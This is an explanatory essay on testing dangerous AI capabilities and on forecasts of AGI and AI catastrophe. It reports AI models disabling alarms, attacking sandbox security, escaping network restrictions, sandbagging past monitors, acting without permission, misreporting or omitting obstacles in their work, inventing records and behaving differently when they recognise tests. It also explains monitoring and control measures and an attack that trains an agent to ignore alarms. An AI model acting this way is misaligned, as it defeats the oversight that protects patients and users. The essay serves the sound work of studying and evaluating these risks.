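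Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to defend its computer network. The agent would read the logs day and night and could block traffic, disconnect machines and install security updates.

| Step | The hospital's agent |
|---|---|
| Name a harm | Staff lose access to patient records and equipment during treatment |
| Describe how it would come about | An intruder plants a false instruction in a log, or the agent switches off alarms that get in the way of its work, and nobody notices in time |
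| Find the ability it needs | Disabling the network's monitoring unnoticed |
| Test for that ability | On a copy of the network, testers tell the agent to disable the monitoring and give it good tools and plenty of time |
| Set a capability threshold | Success in at least 1% of attempts |
| Decide on safeguards | Monitoring runs on a machine the agent can't reach, a person approves any change that affects intensive care, and all other blocks lapse after 15 minutes |
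| Argue that the remaining risk is acceptable | A safety case sets out the claims and the evidence for each |

An OpenAI agent has already switched off alarms in this way, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A user had told it not to send Slack messages, and it took this to include security notifications.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back. The hospital should choose its threshold before the test, because once the score is known, everyone who wants the agent will be tempted to set the threshold just above it. In practice the steps overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in November, presents the capability tests before the analysis of how harm might occur.

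The number of attempts limits what the hospital can conclude. If the agent's true success rate is $p$, the chance that it fails in all of $n$ independent attempts is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1% and $n$ at 300, this is about 5%. So 300 failures in a row are just enough to rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts. The calculation also assumes that the agent is trying and that the copy resembles the real network.

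A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The hospital's main claim might be that no mistake by the agent can cut off an ordinary ward for more than 15 minutes. Writing the claim down makes it easier to find flaws in it. A critic could ask what happens if the agent renews each block as it lapses, and the hospital would then have to limit renewals too. It would also have to compare the remaining risk with the risk of not using the agent, which may mean that nobody watches the network at night.

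Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind. It bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, one of which is that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support that claim: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. No single line of evidence leads to a verdict stronger than "unlikely".

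Several moderately strong arguments can combine into a strong one only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each of two test results is five times as likely from a well-behaved model as from a misaligned one. If the tests are independent, the two results together are 25 times as likely from a well-behaved model. If a misaligned model could pass both by recognising that it was being tested, that figure stays near five. Anthropic says one limitation of its argument is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

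### What the tests have to settle

The hospital needs to know whether the agent can disable the monitoring, whether it tends to do so without being asked, and whether its surroundings would stop it, and each question needs a different kind of test.

When testers measure what a model is able to do, they try to get the best performance they can from it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that involved turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

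A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a poor prompt or left out a tool it needed. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points between two harnesses. A model can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that when testers told Astra to sandbag, the systems that monitor its written reasoning didn't catch it. This doesn't show that Astra would sandbag on its own initiative, but the hospital can't assume that its monitors would notice if it did.

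Testers assess a model's tendency to misbehave by giving it a tempting opportunity and observing what it does. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated setting where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

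AISI got the opposite ranking. It found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks through software that other organisations rely on, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The two results are compatible because the tests gave the models different opportunities for unauthorised action. OpenAI had also strengthened Astra's safety training after the Hugging Face attack, so Astra may have been well prepared for a test modelled on that attack. The hospital would learn more from several different tests than from hundreds of runs of one.

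Finally, testers have to check whether monitoring and isolation work. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. If the hospital's agent made one change a second, it could make 9,000 changes in two and a half hours, compared with 35 in 35 seconds. However, the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so a slow decision could still leave a model running for hours.

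### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's detection that it is being tested. It can make a test of the model's tendencies unreliable, because the model may do what appears to be what the testers want during the test and behave differently in real use.

On 3 November, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published the clearest figures on how often models recognise tests. They tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of OpenAI's Codex. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, and wrongly did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of the cases from real use.

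All six models behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Most people who worry about evaluation awareness expect models to behave better in tests. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain the gap. Those that correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in text, perhaps because they treated the warnings as a trick.

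The comparison between test cases and real ones was approximate and covered only six models, but it is still good evidence that evaluation awareness can bias a result in either direction. In the hospital's drill, an agent that thought the testers were measuring its speed might disconnect machines that it would leave alone on a normal night. Another might be more cautious during the drill than afterwards.

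The figures also exclude cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The problem is growing because more capable models are better at noticing invented data or a tool that gives inconsistent replies. OpenAI says a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

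OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes two methods to use alongside fixed tests, which are monitoring models during training and ordinary use, and giving AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that these auditors found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records. Monitoring ordinary use avoids most of the problem of artificial tests, but it finds a bad tendency only after the model has real access.

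### The decisions of 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. The company won't release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a model at the Critical level needs such safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks on them
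- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal

| Date in 2026 | Model | Judgement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry | Released with safeguards |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI's first model at that level | Released two days later, with its advanced cyber abilities restricted |
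| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Above Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, below its higher one | Released |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Below OpenAI's standard for staying within its authority and reporting what it had done | October release shelved |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement | Released, with tighter access to less restricted versions |

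On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. Over the following weeks, experts watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks. This convinced OpenAI that the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

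Astra's release shows that a "Critical" rating requires stronger safeguards but doesn't forbid release. One safeguard was training the model to refuse more requests. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and watches for suspicious accounts, so the refusal rate alone doesn't measure how safe the whole system is.

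OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests, not because of a capability threshold. The model sometimes continued without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint, the company had to choose between a model that persists with difficult work and one that stays within its authority. The hospital would face the same conflict, because it wants an agent that keeps working on an intrusion but stops when it reaches a system it isn't authorised to access.

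The next model, GPT-6.2, was released seven weeks later. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of poor reporting. GPT-6.2 may have had a milder form of the problem, but Jain's public remarks included no pass mark that outsiders could check it against.

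GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement. None of the GPT-5.6 models had reached that level in July. Anthropic may soon face a similar decision. It told investors that future models might cross its threshold for sharply faster AI-driven research, and admitted that it had not always noticed such acceleration quickly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

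### How armed forces approve weapons

Armed forces have a longer history of assessing dangerous systems before use. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

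An Article 36 review decides whether a weapon is lawful. Operational testing separately checks whether ordinary troops can use it effectively in realistic conditions. A drone might recognise tanks perfectly on a test range but fail in smoke, or confuse a tired operator who has had two days of training. AI companies have no exact equivalent, because they test a general model while their customers decide what it will control. A hospital using the model, for example, would have to run its own operational test with its own night staff and its oldest machines.

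The military process shares some weaknesses with the commercial one. Each state reviews its own weapons, chooses its own method and has no duty to publish the result. A government that badly wants a weapon therefore decides for itself whether the weapon passes review, much as a company decides whether its own profitable model has crossed a threshold.

Both kinds of assessment assume that the system in use will be the one testers examined. Homeland Security News Wire explains that testers can measure how a fixed system performs in known scenarios, but that certification applies only to particular conditions at a particular time. A weapon that keeps learning in combat may no longer match the system they tested.

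Even if the hospital's agent passed every test on the day the hospital approved it, it could become vulnerable later if it learns from the alarms that staff dismiss. An intruder could set off hundreds of harmless alarms of one type until staff dismissed them automatically. The agent would learn to ignore that type, and the intruder would then carry out a real attack that triggers the same type of alarm.

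One answer is to freeze the system and test every update before use. This makes the original approval meaningful again, but a frozen defence falls behind attackers who keep changing their methods. Freezing the model also isn't enough if the agent keeps notes, because a misleading note can change its behaviour as effectively as new training. Another answer is to let the system learn within limits that learning can't change, such as the rule on intensive care, and to repeat a short set of tests every night.

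### Who does the assessing?

AI developers do most of the assessment themselves. They have the models months before anyone else, along with the training records and computing power that thorough tests need, but they also lose money when a release is late. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

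Government institutes have no product to sell, and they can use secret information about attackers. But AISI has no legal power to demand models from companies, so it depends on their cooperation. Its July incident, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, shows that independence doesn't guarantee careful testing.

Outside auditors are useful partly because their results can differ from the developer's own. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the tests for the High level and slightly better overall on those for the Critical level. Two outside firms got different results: Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. Different questions and tools could also explain the disagreement, but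 OpenAI's results alone would not have revealed it.

Auditors need access, and the company that grants it may also decide what they can publish. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, an outside group, assess its models and safety practices. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method of the company's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. METR's agreement is reassuring about the current models, but a weak method gives less reason to trust the next report.

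Governments have begun to require some assessment of dangerous abilities. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How far it is willing to use these powers won't be clear until the first contested case. OpenAI has published a separate framework that explains how its practices fit the EU's code of practice and California's law on frontier AI.

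Illinois requires audits by law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, also provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In either case, an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own rules could approve a company whose threshold was far too high.

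The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads with more than 100 experts, concluded that tests before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. It also said that governments may choose measures that don't work if they act early, but that harm may come first if they wait for strong evidence. The edition predates Astra, but the OpenAI figures from November support its concern about tests.

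### Weaknesses of the method, and the developers' answers

The people who profit from a release usually set the thresholds, decide whether a model has crossed them, and can change them. Anthropic's August report came with revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A critic quoted by thezvi complains that the company has also abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is under control. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one careless company could weaken the standards of the others.

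Amodei replies that Anthropic has made costly decisions for safety, such as delaying its model Mythos. The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including how they test safeguards and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. OpenAI, for its part, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These examples show that developers sometimes act against their short-term interest, but not what a company would do if a delay threatened its survival. That uncertainty is a good reason to give somebody else the power to stop a release.

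Tests also go out of date, so Sarma and colleagues recommend that organisations outside the AI companies keep writing new ones. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental harness, above the 100-fold threshold. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, such tests could no longer rule out dangerous autonomy, so Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on general impressions. OpenAI updated some of Astra's alignment tests less than three weeks after its release.

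Developers answer that they now rely on many kinds of evidence, including monitoring and adversarial audits, so it matters less if one test is no longer useful. This is convincing if the kinds of evidence fail in different ways. But *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that many of that model's evaluators were other Claude models, which may share its blind spots. Anthropic's August risk report also includes a review by Claude, which may catch errors but isn't an independent opinion.

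The hardest dangers to assess are those nobody has foreseen, because testers can't design tests for them. OpenAI's hacking test in July, for instance, was not designed to find out whether hundreds of agents would organise an attack on another company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "foreseeable and material risks".

Auditors that search without a fixed list of harms and monitoring for any unusual behaviour can both reduce this problem. Limits on what a system can do help even when nobody has predicted what might go wrong. The hospital's 15-minute rule works whether the agent has made a mistake, obeyed an intruder or done something its designers never imagined. But it would not bring back patient records the agent had already sent to someone outside.

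## Can anyone put a date on AGI or a probability on catastrophe?

Nobody can do either with much accuracy. Recent forecasts for AGI or something close to it run from 2028 to 2098, and estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe run from well under 1% to about 50%. Anyone who decides on safeguards, budgets or laws still has to assume something about both. How much to trust these numbers depends on how the forecasters produced them and what they were predicting.

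### Where the dates come from

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four expert surveys since 2016 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It collected the newest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

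The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questions the same people repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, so it can see opinions change and check old predictions. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, is open to anyone and combines its users' predictions.

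Trend models extend something measurable into the future. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when AI will automate programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's original model used METR's time horizon to estimate how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, that would take. A much simpler calculation shows how such models work:

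$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

- $t$ is the time until the target.
- $h$ is today's time horizon and $H$ is the horizon that the target requires.
- $d$ is the time in which the horizon doubles.

Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours in spring 2026. If automating programming required a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the horizon would have to double about seven times. That would take 1.7 years at METR's faster doubling time of 89 days, or almost four years at its older figure of 207 days. Reaching a horizon of ten working years would take nearly six years at the slower rate. Nobody knows which horizon is the right target, or whether the trend will last.

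### The latest forecasts side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates have moved from 50 years away to about five years from 2025. The AI Futures entry is the personal median of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters. He had expected an Automated Coder in late 2029 but brought his estimate forward early in 2026. The group's August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives dates that are slightly earlier still.

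| Forecasters | What has to happen | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same researchers | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |
| FRI's experts | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
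| FRI's superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | AI passes set tests of ability, which in some versions include robotics | About 2030 |
| AI Futures (Kokotajlo) | An Automated Coder | Mid-2028, or slightly earlier |

The dates in FRI's rows assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes them earlier than they would be without that condition. The median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who held exactly those views would put the overall chance at 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it would reach 50% sometime between those years.

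Definitions don't explain all the differences in the table. AI Impacts' first definition covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while FRI's leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much. FRI's definition is harder to meet in one respect, because it compares AI with unusually good professionals, but on balance it looks easier. Even so, its date is later. The groups asked different people, at different times and in different ways, which seems to matter at least as much as the definition.

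The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% thought AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report. To count as AGI in the poll, a system only had to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training. The poll is too small to represent the field.

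### How wording moves the answer

The clearest example is AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. The 69-year gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do everything a nurse does, better and more cheaply, can do the nurse's job.

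Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But according to Portfolio, the newer survey asked when every occupation could be automated, not when businesses would automate them, and its researchers don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of software when asked about tasks, but of workplaces without staff, such as a hospital with no nurses, when asked about occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in the 2016 survey, which put full automation 122 years away and machines that could do every task 45 years away.

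Asking the question differently can move the date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same, according to Sarma and colleagues. The method of combining the answers also affects the result. Suppose five researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 5%, 10%, 15%, 80% and 90%. The mean is 40% and the median is 15%, so a journalist could report either that AGI by 2040 is quite likely or that it is not. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and showing the range of responses. It also tries median aggregation, which changes the result substantially, but reports very low confidence that this is an improvement.

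Small probabilities are even more sensitive to wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post, describes a 2023 survey in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in per cent gave a median of 5%, while those who answered in the form "1 in X" gave a figure of roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times smaller. Nobody could base a policy on both answers, and it isn't obvious which better reflects what people believe.

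The Forecasting Research Institute also revised its post *Introducing LEAP* and the underlying report after readers objected to the wording of a result, according to comments on the post. It had treated predictions of what panellists would later think as though they were simple probabilities of events. Its AGI question similarly asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Given how much people disagreed about Astra, a system could meet the definition years before the panel agreed that it did.

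### What the track record shows

The combined forecast for 2025 in AI Futures' survey was about right on benchmark scores but too low on AI companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The respondents' median date for machines better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, but the 2025 results don't clearly favour such early dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Both groups can predict next year's test scores while disagreeing about what those scores will lead to.

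FRI's panel has been too cautious on at least one measure. In the spring, its experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028. Starting from the May result, the horizon would reach eight hours around February 2027 even if it doubled only every 207 days. The experts were therefore predicting a sharp slowdown, and they may be right, but progress had not slowed when they answered.

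### Estimates of catastrophe

AI Impacts also asks how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the newest survey the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. With three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The question has no deadline and includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, though news reports often describe the result as a 10% chance that everyone dies.

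Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the framing of the 2023 version encourages belief in such a threat. The objection has some force, because few people answer "zero" when a serious organisation asks them how likely something is. AI Impacts maintains in its *FAQ* that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand its method. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The two results are compatible, since someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something already happening.

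In 2022, FRI held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether specialists and superforecasters would agree if they argued for long enough. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that participants worked in teams and competed for prizes, and that the organisers expected the two groups' forecasts to converge. In most risk categories, the forecasts did not converge. The AI specialists' median probability for an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters'.

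The Forecasting Research Institute asked its new panel a similar question in 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the event as a catastrophe on that scale "directly caused by AI". Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the panel's median answers.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
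| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

For 2100, the gap has shrunk from almost sixfold to about twofold, nearly all of it because the experts' estimate fell. But different experts answered in 2026. About half of the experts who began the 2022 tournament dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in extreme risks. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, even though half of the original period has passed without a catastrophe. When FRI asked both groups to assume rapid progress in AI, their estimates roughly doubled.

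The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier follow-up project with 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The institute chose participants for their disagreement, so this gap of more than 160-fold doesn't represent experts in general, but it shows that informed people can discuss the same evidence and still reach very different estimates.

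Estimates of catastrophe also depend on how it is defined. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 272 experts considered 24 types of risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. That 10% threshold is over 30 times the FRI experts' estimate for the same year. But the MIT study counted harm as catastrophic if it involved either losses of more than $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. According to the paper on the study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts rated the likelihood only of risks in their own field. They knew those risks well, but people who have spent years on one danger may overrate it.

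Individual estimates vary even more. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone will die because of AI smarter than people at about 50%. Geoffrey Hinton considers 10% within a decade reasonable but adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

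The number 10% now comes up so often that people may simply be repeating it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The median answer was 10.0%, and nine-tenths of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. According to the paper, the models are probably echoing their training data, which includes published polls. Human experts read those polls too, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

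### Carlsmith's six steps

A forecaster can break the argument for catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

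| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
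| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and thought he should add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six steps. He called the estimate "highly-unstable" and said he mainly hoped to make the debate more productive, not to promote a particular number.

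The result is unstable. The third and fifth steps, on how hard safe systems are to build and whether the damage grows out of control, are both at 40%. Raising both to 70% gives a result of 15.7%, while lowering both to 20% gives 1.3%. Two people could agree on every other step, hold defensible views on these two, and still reach final probabilities that differ twelvefold.

In May 2022, about a year after he made the report public, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can't explain the whole increase, because even setting the first step of his calculation to 100% would raise the product only to 7.9%. He probably became more worried about later steps as well. Both estimates predate ChatGPT, so they don't show what the same method would produce today.

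### What multiplying can hide

The probability of each step has to assume that the earlier steps have already gone badly, and people find that hard to estimate. Suppose controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be difficult or easy. If it is difficult, each of three steps toward disaster has an 80% chance. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who doesn't know which is true would give each step 45%, and multiplying three of those gives 9%. The true chance is about 26%, because all three steps tend to happen together if control is difficult.

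Multiplying the probabilities of each step in an argument also gives only the risk from the route that the argument describes. Carlsmith's argument covers misaligned systems that seek power, but not people who misuse AI or a war that AI helps to start. If three independent routes to catastrophe each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 14%.

The number of steps is the author's choice too. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument but divides it differently, and includes a separate claim that some systems will know they are AI and whether they are in training. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, and ten multiply to 11%. If people rarely give any step 99%, a longer list will make almost any event look unlikely. A persuasive story can have the opposite effect, because readers who have imagined the first four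 steps may believe the fifth too easily.

A figure such as 5.1% also looks more precise than it is. Lowering all six of Carlsmith's numbers by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising them by ten, with the last one capped at 100%, gives 12.7%. Hardly anyone can tell from the evidence whether one of these steps deserves 40% or 50%. The method is still useful because two people can see which steps they disagree on, which they can't do by comparing only their final figures.

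All these estimates also can't be checked against a past frequency. A weather forecaster who often says "10% chance of rain" can count how many of those days were wet. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts to learn from, and for extinction there could never be any. If one person puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 5% and another puts it at 0.1%, they give a 95% and a 99.9% chance of avoiding it. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would therefore be only slight evidence for the second estimate over the first.

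Deciding whom to trust is therefore difficult. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone good at judging how governments will respond to an accident. Superforecasters are better at probabilities, but they earned their reputation on questions that could be settled within a few years, so their record only weakly supports an estimate about 2100.

### Planning for scenarios

Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend that governments stop trying to agree on a date or probability. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack like the one on 11 September 2001 without first agreeing how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need preparation. A government could plan for AGI in the same way, using one scenario where it arrives within a few years and others where it takes decades.

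The second part of the advice is to decide in advance which observations will change the plan. Besides the automation of more than half of AI research, RAND's examples include an AI system that completes several-week software projects on its own. The evidence needed depends on the decision. Safety measures should follow what AI can do, workforce policy can wait for changes in jobs and productivity, and investment in innovation should continue regardless of the forecasts.

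A useful trigger specifies a measurement, who will make it and what action will follow. For example, a health ministry could decide now that every hospital must move its intensive-care equipment to a separate network within 60 days if an independent tester reports an AI agent taking over a realistic hospital network while defenders are on duty. The ministry should set this rule before anyone knows the test result, as with a capability threshold.

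Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and the researchers who checked it corrected invented references, outdated facts and overconfident claims. They saw no sign that the errors biased the conclusions in one direction, but they acknowledge that different models may share blind spots. Readers can judge the planning advice on its merits, since little of it depends on the facts that models tend to get wrong.

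A more serious objection is that planners who don't use probabilities still need some way to rank dangers, because a ministry can't prepare equally for AI, a pandemic, a flood and a solar storm. Calling one scenario "plausible" and leaving out another involves a rough judgement of probability, and that judgement is harder to challenge without a stated number.

Often, however, a planner needs only to know whether the probability is above a certain level. A precaution is worth its cost on average if

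$$p>\frac{C}{f\,L}$$

- $p$ is the chance of the catastrophe without the precaution.
- $C$ is what the precaution costs.
- $f$ is the share of the risk that it removes.
- $L$ is the loss if the catastrophe happens.

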